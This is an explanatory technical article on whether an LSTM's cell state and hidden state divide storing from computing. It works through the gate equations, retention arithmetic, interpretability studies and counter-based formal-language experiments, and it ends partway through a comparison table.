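# Do the LSTM's cell state and hidden state divide storing from computing?

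## The two states of an LSTM and the claim that they divide the work

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network for sequences, such as the words of a sentence or the hourly readings of a weather station. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced it in 1997. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), LSTMs dominated sequence learning from 2011 until transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, began to displace them in 2017. An LSTM reads a sequence one element at a time and carries two vectors (lists of numbers) from each step to the next, a cell state, c, and a hidden state, h. Textbooks often call c the memory and h the working output, which suggests that c stores and h computes. We can test part of this claim from the LSTM's equations, but we need experiments to find out whether trained networks divide the work this way.

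### Recurrent networks

Suppose a model has to predict the next word of a text. A simple method counts which words tend to follow the last few. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a model that looks back only two words: after "London is the biggest city in" it has nothing but "city in" to go on, so it may well continue with "India". A recurrent neural network (RNN) has no such fixed window. It keeps a vector, the hidden state, and updates it at every step from the new input and the vector's own previous value:

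$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

$x_t$ is the input at step t (for text, a vector that represents a word), and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous step. W and U are matrices of weights, and b is a vector of offsets called biases. Training adjusts all three. The function tanh squashes each number to between −1 and 1. The network uses the same W, U and b at every step, so it can take a sequence of any length. Another layer turns $h_t$ into a prediction.

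In this design, the single vector both produces the current prediction and holds the only record of everything that came before, and each step rewrites all of it. Ghojogh and Ghodsi (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, work out what this does to a small change in the state. Ignoring the squashing, a change along a direction that U only scales by a factor λ is multiplied by λ to the power t after t steps. With λ = 0.9, about half a percent of the change remains after 50 steps. With λ = 1.1, it has grown 117-fold. The error signals used in training run backwards through the same steps and shrink or grow in the same way, which is the vanishing or exploding gradient problem. *Deep Learning for Physicists* puts the typical memory of a simple RNN at about ten steps and that of a well-trained LSTM at several hundred.

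### The LSTM equations

The LSTM adds the cell state to this scheme, along with three gates that regulate what goes into it, what stays and what comes out. In the modern form:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
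$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The first three lines give the forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o. The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so a gate acts as a multiplier. The fourth line gives the candidate, $\tilde{c}$, which is the proposed new content. It uses the same formula as the simple RNN. Each of the four lines has its own weights: a matrix W for the current input, a matrix U for the previous hidden state, and a bias b.

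In the last two lines, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The new cell state is the old one scaled by the forget gate, plus the candidate scaled by the input gate. The new hidden state is the squashed cell state scaled by the output gate. All of these vectors have the same length, and a unit is one entry of c together with the matching entries of h and the gates. Both states usually start at zero. Only h goes on to the next LSTM layer, if there is one, or to the layer that makes the prediction.

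Information therefore passes from one step to the next by two routes. The cell path carries the old c directly to the new c through the forget gate. The feedback path carries the old h through the U matrices into the next step's gates and candidate.

The 1997 LSTM had no forget gate, as Ghojogh and Ghodsi recount, so c passed to the next step with a fixed weight of 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called this the constant error carousel. Felix Gers and colleagues added the forget gate in 2000. Some variants also have "peephole" connections, which feed c straight into the gates.

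### One update in numbers

Take one unit with an old cell state of 2. Let the forget and input gates both stand at 1, the candidate at 0.5 and the output gate at 0.9. A sigmoid never quite reaches 1, but a saturated gate, one very close to 0 or 1, behaves almost as if it did. Then:

$$c = 1 \times 2 + 1 \times 0.5 = 2.5$$
$$h = 0.9 \times \tanh(2.5) \approx 0.9 \times 0.987 \approx 0.89$$

Now suppose that at the next step f = 1, i = 0 and o = 0. The cell state stays at 2.5, but the hidden state drops to 0, so the unit passes nothing to the rest of the network. If the output gate returns to 0.9 one step later, with f and i unchanged, the hidden state returns to 0.89. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that a cell can gather information over many steps without affecting the rest of the network, then suddenly take effect when its output gate opens.

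The value stayed in the cell state c until it was needed, then appeared in the hidden state h when the output gate opened. This behaviour makes it natural to say that the two states divide the work.

### Why the two states are not independent

Each state depends on the other. The network computes h from c and the output gate, and it computes the next c using gates and a candidate that all depend on h.

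We can see how tightly the two states are coupled from how much each new state changes when each old state changes a little. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) sets out these derivatives as a matrix with four blocks: old c to new c, old h to new c, old c to new h, and old h to new h. In general none of the four is zero, but the worked example shows how unequal they can be. If the old c rises from 2 to 2.1 and everything else stays fixed, the new c rises by the full 0.1 because f = 1, but h rises by only about 0.002 because tanh is almost flat at 2.5. If instead an entry of the previous h rises by 0.1 and feeds the candidate with a weight of 1, the candidate rises from 0.5 to about 0.57, and c rises with it. The same increase would have almost no effect through the forget and input gates, because a saturated sigmoid barely responds to small changes.

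The feedback path also lets units affect one another, which the cell path cannot do. Entry-by-entry multiplication never mixes units, so on the cell path each unit's c depends only on its own past. But every gate receives the whole of the previous h, which couples the cell states of all the units, as Hirschi (2026) notes in *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning*. The content of one unit can therefore affect what another unit keeps only through h.

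So the full state of an LSTM is the pair (h, c). *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) states this in a parenthesis, then follows common practice and analyses h as the main variable, as if the next h depended only on the last h. This shorthand leaves out information held in c. In the example above, with the output gate at 0, h is 0 whether c is 2.5 or −2.5, but h differs between the two cases as soon as the gate opens.

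### The claim in two strengths

Hirschi writes that the hidden state is "interpretable as the short-term memory" and the cell state "interpretable as the long-term memory". *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* uses nearly the same terms. Some authors read the division into the name itself. *Long Short-term Memory RNN* (2021), for example, explains "long short-term memory" as the long-term c plus the short-term h. This is probably a misreading. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, the long-term memory of a simple RNN is its weights, which change slowly in training, and the short-term memory is its activations, which pass from step to step. The memory cell is a kind of storage in between. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) takes the name to mean that the unit has "a relatively long short-term memory". On that reading, the name describes how long the memory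 lasts and doesn't assign roles to the two vectors.

The claim itself comes in two strengths that are worth keeping apart.

- **Strong form:** c only keeps values, and h only computes.
- **Weak form:** long-lived information sits in c, and information in current use appears in h.

Much of the applied literature needs only the weak form of the claim. *Data-Driven Reduced-Complexity Modeling of Fluid Flows* (2026), for example, describes h as the state used for prediction and c as a longer memory, without ruling out other roles for either.

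To test either form of the claim, we need to define storing and computing. A state *stores* a value if the value stays unchanged in it until the network uses it. A state *computes* if its value changes, or combines with others, as a function of other values. The gates make this distinction fairly concrete for the cell state. A unit stores when f = 1 and i = 0. When f = 0 and i = 1, it replaces its old value with the whole candidate, which is where the computing happened. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes a network in which one unit does the first and another does the second. A network that did nothing else would fit the strong form's description of c.

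The worked example does not fit the strong form. With both gates at 1, the unit turned 2 into 2.5, a value that depends on both the old value and the new content. By the definition above, this is computing, and it took place in c. If a running total counted as storage, almost anything c does would count too, and the claim would exclude very little. Under the stricter definition, the strong form is a definite claim that units in trained networks should hold or replace values and not add them up, though nothing in the equations ensures this.

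The other half of the strong form, that h only computes, also has a problem. Only the squashing and the output gate act on c to produce h. The matrices that combine values from different units act on h afterwards, to help compute the next step's gates and candidate, and much of the result goes into c. It would be more accurate to say that h supplies the values on which the network computes.

The equations also allow h to store information that c does not. Hirschi holds that h preserves nothing of the past unless c does, which is a reasonable expectation because h has no direct path from its own old value, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. For example, a unit can store one bit in h alone if its c stays at 2, so that tanh(c) is about 0.96, and its output gate depends on its own previous hidden value as $o_t = \sigma(20h_{t-1} - 10)$. If h was 0.96, the gate is almost exactly 1 and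 h stays at about 0.96. If h was 0, the gate is almost 0 and h stays near 0. The unit holds the bit indefinitely, and c carries none of it because c is 2 in both cases. This example doesn't show whether training ever finds such a solution.

Some engineers have adopted the division as a design principle. *LSTMem* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory to a language model whose own weights stay frozen. Each layer gets one matrix that accumulates history and another, the hidden matrix, that exposes part of it, with the aim of "separating memory accumulation from memory expression". Adding this memory to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open language model, raised its score on a benchmark of memory over long interactions by 15.54 points. The result suggests that a divided memory can be useful, but it is weak evidence about ordinary LSTMs, partly because LSTMem separates the two roles more than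 an LSTM does. Its gates take no direct input from the same layer's previous hidden matrix.

### Cutting, reading and editing

Researchers have three main ways to find out what a state does in a trained network.

The first method is *ablation*, which replaces an activation with zero or its average, or removes a component altogether, to see what the network loses. Ablating a trained network shows what that network relies on, while removing a component and retraining shows what a network could do without. In *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) retrained simplified LSTMs. They replaced the candidate's formula with a linear function of the current input, so it no longer used the previous h. In further variants, they also removed the output gate, or removed h from the gates as well. They kept settings that earlier work had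 tuned for the full LSTM, which biases the comparison against the simplified versions.

Researchers read a network's states with a *probe* (or diagnostic classifier), a simple classifier trained to recover some property from the network's activations. They run the network over many sequences, record c and h at each step, label each record with the property (say, whether the subject of the sentence was plural), fit the classifier on some of the records and test it on the rest. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the classifier can pick up, but not that the network uses it. Since h is a gated copy of c, a probe will often succeed on both while the output gates are open, so comparing the two is more informative at steps where the gates are nearly closed.

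An *intervention* sets an activation to a chosen value and follows the effect on behaviour. For example, *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* nudges h at one moment, switches the input off and follows how the network evolves. An edit to c affects h in the same step only if the researcher makes it before the network computes h; otherwise h reflects the old value until the next step.

The two forms of the claim make different predictions for a network that has taken in a value and must wait some steps before using it:

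| Test during the wait | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Cut c | The value is gone, and h cannot restore it | Most long-lived information is gone; h may restore some |
| Cut h for one step | The value survives intact | The value mostly survives, with some damage |
| Read c and h | A probe finds the value in c at every step, in unchanged form, and in h only around the time of use | A probe recovers old information better from c, and h does best on what the current step needs |
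| Edit c | The network later acts exactly as if it had taken in the other value | Later behaviour shifts towards the other value |
| Edit h | The effect passes, and the stored value does not change | The effect is usually brief, but can last if it changes what the network writes into c |

The second row is ambiguous. If cutting h destroys the value, either h held part of it, or the gates erased it from c because they lost their usual input. To tell these apart, a researcher can record the gate values from an undisturbed run and impose them during the cut. If the value now survives, h was controlling the storage but not holding the value.

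## How the cell state keeps a value over time

Both forms of the claim assume that c can hold a value for a long time. The LSTM's inventors gave it this ability to solve a training problem, and we can calculate from the equations how long a value can last for any given gate settings. Whether trained networks use this ability has to be measured. Most of the early evidence came from observing cells and gates in running networks, which is weaker evidence than the results of removing or editing them.

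### The constant error carousel

*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) starts from the vanishing gradient problem. Each step back in time multiplies the error signal by a connection's weight and by the slope of a unit's squashing function. The slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 0.25, so the signal shrinks with any weight smaller than 4. With a weight of 2, each step at least halves the signal, and after 20 steps no more than a millionth is left. Larger weights don't generally help, because they push the sigmoid towards its flat ends, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows.

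Hochreiter and Schmidhuber then asked what a single unit, connected to itself with weight w, would need in order to pass the error back unchanged. If φ is the unit's squashing function and "net" is its total input, the condition is

$$\varphi'(\text{net}) \cdot w = 1$$

at every step. Only a straight line meets this condition for all inputs. The simplest choice is φ(x) = x and w = 1, which means no squashing at all. But a unit like that, if nothing else comes in, also has the same value at the next step as it has now. Passing errors back unchanged and keeping a value unchanged turn out to be the same property. This is the constant error carousel, and it is why the cell state adds where a simple RNN rewrites.

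A useful unit also has connections to other units, and these cause trouble. Suppose one ordinary weight brings input into the unit. That weight has to let in the value worth storing and also keep out everything irrelevant that arrives later, so training pulls it in two directions. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added the input gate to deal with this, and the output gate to deal with the matching conflict on the way out. In the notation used here, their update was

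$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

One of their tests shows how much the additive update achieves alone. The network reads a sequence that begins with one of two symbols, continues with 99 others and ends with a repeat of the first symbol, which the network has to predict. A simple recurrent network trained with a standard algorithm of the time solved the task with a gap of 4 steps in 78% of runs at its best learning rate, but never with a gap of 10. An LSTM with one memory cell solved the 100-step version in every run, after about 5,000 training sequences on average. In a harder task, with hundreds of possible distractor symbols, LSTMs succeeded with gaps of at least 1,000 steps.

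The one-cell network had an input gate but no output gate, and it did not squash the cell state before outputting it, so its cell state c and hidden state h were the same number. Holding a symbol for 100 steps required an additive update but not separate cell and hidden states.

The 1997 training algorithm also favoured storing old information in c. It stopped the error signal from passing back to earlier steps through the gates or the candidate, so over long gaps the signal could travel only along the cell path. Current software usually doesn't block the signal this way, so a modern LSTM can in principle learn to carry old information through h as well. We therefore can't infer what a modern LSTM does from the 1997 design.

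### The forget gate

With a fixed weight of 1, a cell can lose a value only if the network adds its opposite. If the additions mostly have the same sign, c drifts away from zero to where the squashing function is nearly flat, and the gradient vanishes after all. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber countered this drift by starting the input gates close to 0. They also reset the network's activations after every training sequence.

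When a continuous stream has no marked endings, there is no obvious time to reset the cell state. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, turned standard benchmark tasks into continual ones and found that every algorithm they reviewed failed, including the LSTM. They replaced the fixed weight of 1 with the forget gate, so that a cell could learn when to clear itself. This version solved the continual tasks easily.

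The forget gate made retention something the network has to learn. We can see exactly what it controls by differentiating the modern update while holding the current input and the previous hidden state fixed. The gates and the candidate are then constants, and for each unit

$$\left.\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}}\right|_{x_t,\,h_{t-1}} = f_t$$

The condition after the bar matters because, in a running network, a change to the old cell state can also reach the new one through the feedback path. In *The Homunculus in Deep Learning*, a master's thesis on how LSTMs learn their gates, Fan (2026) states that f is the derivative along the direct path only.

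Over several steps, the direct derivatives multiply. The product of the forget gates is the fraction of an old value that remains in the cell state, and also the fraction of the error signal that passes back along the direct path. If every forget gate is 1, the product is 1, as in the constant error carousel.

### The cell state as a weighted sum

If c starts at zero, we can substitute each update into the next and see what the cell state contains. For a single unit:

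$$c_1 = i_1\tilde{c}_1$$
$$c_2 = i_2\tilde{c}_2 + f_2 i_1\tilde{c}_1$$
$$c_3 = i_3\tilde{c}_3 + f_3 i_2\tilde{c}_2 + f_3 f_2 i_1\tilde{c}_1$$

The pattern continues, and Levy and colleagues write it in general form as

$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \Big( i_j \odot \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k \Big) \odot \tilde{c}_j$$

The cell state c is a weighted sum of all past candidates. Each candidate's weight is the input gate at the time it was written, multiplied by every forget gate since. A weight can shrink over time but never grow. The weights need not add up to 1, and Levy and colleagues note that their total can be as large as the number of steps, so c is not an average.

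Under the strict definition, a unit stores a value when one old candidate has a weight near 1 and all later terms are near 0. If several terms have substantial weights, c holds their total, and nothing that reads only this unit can separate them. The total can still be useful, for instance as a count.

The weights and the candidates in the formula both depend on earlier hidden states, so c is not a linear function of the past. Levy and colleagues' retrained models suggest that the candidates' dependence on those states often matters little for language tasks.

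### How long a value lasts

If a forget gate stays at a constant f and the network adds nothing to the cell state, a fraction fⁿ of the stored value remains after n steps.

| Forget gate | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps | Left after 1,000 steps | Steps until half is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | practically nothing | about 7 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | about 69 |
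| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 693 |

To keep a value for many steps, the forget gate must stay very close to 1. A gate at 0.9 loses almost all of the value within 100 steps. With small random weights and biases, an untrained forget gate starts near 0.5, which leaves about a thousandth of the value after 10 steps. Fan mentions the usual remedy of starting the forget gate with a positive bias. If the gate's other inputs are zero, a bias of 1 puts it at about 0.73, and 4% of the value remains after 10 steps. A bias of 5 puts it at 0.993, and about half remains after 100 steps.

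A stored value can shrink and still be useful. If a unit records a yes or a no as +2 or −2, the sign is still readable after the value has shrunk to a tenth of its size, provided the network has added little else to it in the meantime.

### Cells that track quotes, lines and indentation

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, looked for this kind of retention in LSTMs trained to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and in the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). The networks had one to three layers of 64 to 512 units each. To see what a unit did, they coloured each character by the unit's value of tanh(c), the squashed cell state before the output gate is applied.

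Some units followed features that a reader can recognise. One switched on inside quotation marks. Another started high on each line and fell a little with every character until the line break. In the kernel code, one unit increased as the indentation got deeper, and others switched on inside comments, strings or the condition of an "if" statement.

Of these units, the quote unit comes closest to storing in the strict sense, since it takes a value at the opening mark and holds it until the closing one. The line-length unit changes with every character, so it is more like a clock. A forget gate slightly below 1 or a small negative addition at each step could cause this change, but the coloured text doesn't show which. Either way, the unit is useful because its value changes, which fits poorly with the idea that c only stores values.

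The quote unit tracked a quotation of about 230 characters, although training unrolled the network for only 100 steps at a time, so no error signal could have linked quotation marks that far apart. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the unit first learned from shorter quotations and then generalised. This seems plausible because an LSTM applies the same weights at every step. If the gates have learned to leave the value unchanged on ordinary characters, they can do the same throughout a longer quotation.

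With a forget gate at 0.99 and nothing added, 10% of the value would remain after 230 steps. To keep half of it, the gate would have to average about 0.997. So either the unit's forget gate stayed extremely close to 1, the network used a decayed value, or additions to the cell state restored some of the value along the way.

Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate was left-saturated (below 0.1) or right-saturated (above 0.9). Several forget gates were almost always above 0.9, and they describe the corresponding cells as "nearly perfect integrators". No forget gate was almost always below 0.1, so they found no cell that worked in a purely feed-forward way, discarding its old value at each step. In the first layer, most gates spent their time between the two thresholds. Karpathy and colleagues saw this in all their models but could not explain it. The first layer may handle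 short stretches of text while the layers above retain information for longer, but nobody can tell that from the gate statistics alone.

The threshold of 0.9 is too loose for questions about long memory. A forget gate fixed at 0.91 would count as right-saturated all of the time, but the cell would lose more than 99.9% of a value within 100 steps. The statistics therefore can't distinguish a cell that keeps a value for the length of a word from one that keeps it for a page. An integrator, in the literal sense, also adds up its inputs, which is computing by the strict definition.

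A behavioural test gives some independent support for long retention. Karpathy and colleagues compared an LSTM with a model that predicts from only the last 20 characters, and sorted the closing braces in the kernel code by distance to the matching opening brace. The LSTM was only slightly better when the braces were within 20 characters of each other. Its advantage grew at distances up to about 60 characters, then slowly declined. The network as a whole clearly used information from more than 20 characters back, but it carried both c and h across those characters, and the test doesn't separate their contributions.

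Hand-picked cells may also make the cell state look tidier than it is. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured how much each word changes each unit on average, and found that a typical word changes nearly all of them. The paper compared a two-layer LSTM with a simple RNN of the same width, both trained on a standard corpus of English text. The LSTM's cell state changed less from word to word, and in fewer units, which the paper offers as a possible reason for the LSTM's longer memory. This fits the idea that c retains information, but it is little evidence of how c differs from h. The paper examined only c, because c "is considered to maintain long-term memory". Testing that assumption would require the same measurement on the LSTM's own hidden state.

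### Why an open forget gate does not prove storage

An open forget gate keeps the old value in the sum, but it doesn't keep new values out. Suppose a unit starts with c = 2, and for two steps its forget gate and input gate are both at 1 and its candidate is −1. The cell state goes from 2 to 1 to 0, even though the forget gate stays open.

Strictly speaking, the old value has left a trace. Had the unit started at −2, it would now be at −4, so the difference between the two cases is intact. But the rest of the network sees only the present total, and to work back to the original it would need to know what had been added since. If the additions vary from one text to the next, they bury the old value. For plain copying, as Fan points out, the input gate has to be near 0 while the forget gate is near 1. (A candidate near 0 would do as well.)

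The opposite case is less familiar. A value can last even though the forget gate leaks. Let f be 0.9, keep the output gate open, and let the network add 0.2 whenever the unit's previous h was positive and subtract 0.2 whenever it was negative. Then

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.2 = 2$$

and the unit stays at 2 for as long as we like. A unit at −2 stays at −2 in the same way. After 100 steps, almost nothing is left of the original write, and recent candidates make up practically the whole value. The bit survives because h carries its sign into each new candidate. An observer who watched only c would see a perfectly constant value and would probably call it storage in the cell state.

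Karpathy and colleagues' coloured text fits this refreshing scheme about as well as it fits plain copying. An ablation could distinguish the two, but only if it were long enough. If a researcher set h to zero for one step, so that the network added nothing, c would drop to 1.8 and then climb back. If the ablation lasted 30 steps, c would fall to about 0.08, where a small disturbance could flip its sign. With plain copying and the gates held at their normal values, c would keep its value even through the longer ablation.

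### How a network learns to keep its forget gates open

The cell state can keep a value while its forget gates are open, but training has to open them first. Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, argue that the standard account of LSTMs skips this step. In that account, gates keep gradients from vanishing, but the network computes those gates from its own previous state and learns them from the same gradients. The title refers to a fallacy in old theories of vision, which explained sight by a little man inside the head who looks at the images, without explaining how he sees.

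In their derivation, the learning signal for a forget gate is the error that reaches $c_t$ multiplied by the cell's value one step earlier. The signal is therefore weak if that value was close to zero or if little error reaches $c_t$. Error from a much later step arrives mainly through the forget gates in between, so those gates would already have to be fairly open for much of it to reach $c_t$.

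To see how much this matters, Fan and colleagues built a task that requires a network to remember one token and compare it with another. In the two-class version, each sequence contains two informative tokens, each a 0 or a 1, among filler tokens. At the end, the network must output whether the two differ. In a hard sample, the informative tokens come first and last, so the network must carry the first across the entire sequence. In an easy sample, both fall somewhere in the last ten positions. A four-class version adds a second pair of informative tokens, 2 and 3, and the network must also identify which pair the sequence uses. All test sequences were hard, and each result is an average over 25 runs.

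Fan and colleagues first trained ten-unit LSTMs only on hard samples of the four-class task. The LSTMs learned short sequences but fell to about 50% accuracy on long ones, which is the score of a network that identifies the pair from the last token and then guesses. When 20% of the training samples were easy, mean accuracy stayed at roughly 90% or more at every length tested. GRUs, which are gated networks with a single state vector, behaved similarly. Simple RNNs stayed near 50% on long sequences even with easy samples and 24 units. So the LSTM could hold a token over long gaps, but training on hard samples alone did not produce the gate settings it needed.

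Part of what the network learns from the easy samples appears to be a general rule for keeping a stored token. When Fan and colleagues gave easy samples only for the tokens 2 and 3, accuracy on 0 and 1 also rose, to about 70–85% on longer sequences. Both pairs share the same fillers, so a network that has learned to leave its state unchanged on a filler can do so for any stored token. In a follow-up on the two-class task, very narrow easy windows worked less well than intermediate ones, probably because they leave too few fillers for the network to train on.

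The failure on hard samples may depend considerably on the gates' initial values. Fan and colleagues drew the gate biases from a small range around zero, so their forget gates began near 0.5. At that setting, the direct path passes on about one part in 10³⁰ across 100 steps. The 1997 LSTM, whose direct path has a fixed weight of 1, learned gaps of 1,000 steps from training data that contained no short examples. The tasks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the forget gate caused some of the learning problem. A large positive forget-gate bias might remove much of the difficulty, and repeating the hard-only experiment with one would test this.

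Fan and colleagues also examined two LSTMs trained on the two-class task with 100-token sequences, one on hard samples only and one with 40% easy samples. Every three epochs (passes through the training data), they averaged the forget gates over all units, separately for fillers and for each informative token. In the network that learned the task, the forget gates rose on fillers, as expected if the network was learning to keep the first token. Fan and colleagues add that this average alone cannot show whether the state is preserved, because the input gate and the candidate also affect c.

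They therefore measured how far the state moves at each step, and found that in the successful network it moved less on fillers than on informative tokens. But the state they measured was h, and this measurement can't distinguish between two explanations for a steady h. The output gates may have been open, so that h carried a copy of the first token throughout the wait. That would contradict the strong form's prediction that a stored value appears in h only around the time it is used. Or the output gates may have been nearly closed, so that h stayed near zero while c stored the token.

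The task doesn't settle the question either, because a network can solve it without any feedback from h. One unit can record that a 0 has appeared and another that a 1 has appeared. Both ignore fillers, and at the end the two tokens differ exactly when both units are set. Fan and colleagues' results confirm that feedback is unnecessary here. They tested minLSTM, a simplified network that computes its gates and candidates from the current token alone. With easy samples in the training data, it reached 100% on the two-class task in every run and at every length.

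Together with the quote cell, this is good evidence that some units in trained LSTMs retain values over tens or hundreds of steps. These studies leave open whether h also retains the values, as a copy or as part of a loop that refreshes them, because none of them measured both states while the value was being held or ablated one of the two.

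## Counting in the cell state

To check whether a text closes as many brackets as it opens, a network can keep a running total, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. The total has to be kept between brackets and updated at each one, so whatever holds it both stores and computes. If trained LSTMs keep such totals in c, the strong form of the claim is wrong about c. Counting tasks give clearer evidence on this than the line-length unit that Karpathy and colleagues found, because we know exactly what the total should be after every symbol.

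### Counter machines

A counter machine is an abstract computer that decides whether a string of symbols belongs to a given set, called a language. It has a control, which is always in one of a fixed number of states, and k counters, which hold whole numbers. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses a simplified version in which each symbol determines whether the machine adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, leaves it alone or resets it to 0. The control then changes state depending on the symbol, its current state and whether each counter is at zero. It gets no other information about the counters, so it can't distinguish 5 from 6. At the end of the string, the machine accepts or rejects based on its state and which counters are at zero.

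The standard example is the language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It contains "aabb" but not "aab" or "abab". A machine with no counters can't recognise this language, because n can be larger than its number of states. One counter is enough if it goes up for each a and down for each b, while the control records whether the b's have begun and moves permanently into a rejecting state if an a follows a b. The machine accepts if, at the end of the string, the b's have begun and the counter is at 0. It needs the control as well as the counter, because "abab" also brings the counter back to 0.

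The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ (where c is a letter, not the cell state) needs two counters. Each a raises the first counter, each b lowers the first and raises the second, and each c lowers the second.

### Gate settings for a counter

Weiss and colleagues show that a single LSTM unit can carry out all four counter operations if its gates saturate:

| Operation | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New cell state |
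|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | old value + 1 |
| Subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | old value − 1 |
| Hold | 1 | 0 | any | old value |
| Reset | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

When both gates are at 1, the unit adds if the candidate is positive and subtracts if it is negative. The current symbol and, where necessary, the previous hidden state determine which operation the network performs.

Here is the counting unit on "aaabbb", with its output gate held at 1. Another unit records whether the b's have begun.

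| Symbol read | Candidate | c | h = tanh(c) | Have the b's begun? | Accept if the string ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1 | 1 | 0.762 | no | no |
| a | +1 | 2 | 0.964 | no | no |
| a | +1 | 3 | 0.995 | no | no |
| b | −1 | 2 | 0.964 | yes | no |
| b | −1 | 1 | 0.762 | yes | no |
| b | −1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |

One more b would take c to −1 and h to −0.762, and the network would reject the string.

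The cell state c holds the total, and the addition also happens there. The gates and the candidate determine the operation. The classifier that accepts or rejects the string receives only the hidden state h, so it has to test for zero using h. This test leaves a fairly wide margin for error, because h is 0 at a count of 0 and already 0.762 at a count of 1.

But h is a poor record of the total. Both tanh(5) and tanh(6) round to 1.000, and from a count of about 10 upwards, the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use rounds tanh to exactly 1. So we can tell from h whether the count is positive, negative or zero, but little about its size. If we erased c at a count of 50, we could not recover the count from this unit's h. Still, h is enough for a counter machine, because the machine's control only tests whether the count is zero.

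The squashing may even help the counter. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) points out that a saturated hidden state makes the gates more stable, which keeps the cell state consistent. If h kept growing with the count, the gates' inputs would grow too, and the size of each step could change. Since h barely changes after a count of 3 or 4, the gates receive almost the same input at a count of 4 as at 400.

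### An exact counter built by hand

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, followed this recipe to build a three-unit LSTM for aⁿbⁿ, setting every weight by hand. Their network reads one symbol at a time and predicts the next. It gave the right answers on every string up to n = 1,500, the longest they tested, and they argue that it is correct for any n.

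Biases of 127 hold the forget and input gates at 1. A start symbol writes a 1 into two of the cells, where it stays. The remaining cell holds the number of a's so far minus the number of b's. All the weights from the previous hidden state to the gates and the candidate are 0, so this network does not use the feedback path.

The counting unit's output gate opens only when the current symbol is b. During the a's, the unit's c increases by 1 at each step while its h stays at 0. After 1,000 a's, c is 1,000, but a probe that read only h could not detect the total. Once the b's begin, h shows whether any a's remain unmatched. When the total reaches 0, every entry of h is 0, and the output layer's biases predict the end of the string.

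The network doesn't need to record that the b's have begun, because it only makes predictions. After any b it assigns almost no probability to an a, so an a in the wrong place counts against the string as soon as it appears.

This network fits the weak form of the claim almost exactly, because c holds the long-lived total and h contains only what the current prediction requires. It is also a counterexample to the strong form, because c changes at every a and every b. But since the network is hand-built, it only shows what an LSTM can do.

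### What trained networks learned

Gers and Schmidhuber trained LSTMs on the languages aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ in 2001. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber, 2018) recounts that one unit was enough for aⁿbⁿ and two for aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The cell states and gates showed the networks counting up and down at the expected places. In *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, Gers and Schmidhuber write that, to their knowledge, their LSTMs were the first recurrent networks to learn a language as complex as aⁿbⁿcⁿ.

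*Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, a follow-up by Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, trained two-cell LSTMs with peephole connections on aⁿbⁿcⁿ. With ordinary gradient descent and training strings up to n = 10, the networks handled strings up to n = 28 on average and n = 52 at best. Training on strings up to n = 40 was enough for them to handle every n up to 500, the limit of the test. A training method based on Kalman filters, which uses all the data so far at each weight update, did much better with training strings up to n = 10, and one run reached n = 10,000.

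In the solutions they describe, one cell compares the a's with the b's and the other compares the b's with the c's. When the c's begin, the gates reset the cell that has finished its comparison, emptying it. A small recent re-run with peepholes, cybertronai's *anbn-anbncn*, also trained its networks up to n = 10. Its five networks for aⁿbⁿ reached at least n = 65, and those for aⁿbⁿcⁿ reached between n = 18 and n = 29.

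Weiss and colleagues compared LSTMs without peepholes to GRUs. Each network had one layer of ten units and learned to accept or reject whole strings. The training strings went up to n = 100 for aⁿbⁿ and n = 50 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and they trained each network until it classified a separate set of examples perfectly.

| Language | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | Correct up to n = 256. Beyond that, it rejects the right string and accepts one with an extra b. | Accepts an extra b when n is above 38, and two extra when n is above 97. Rejects the right string when n is above 198. |
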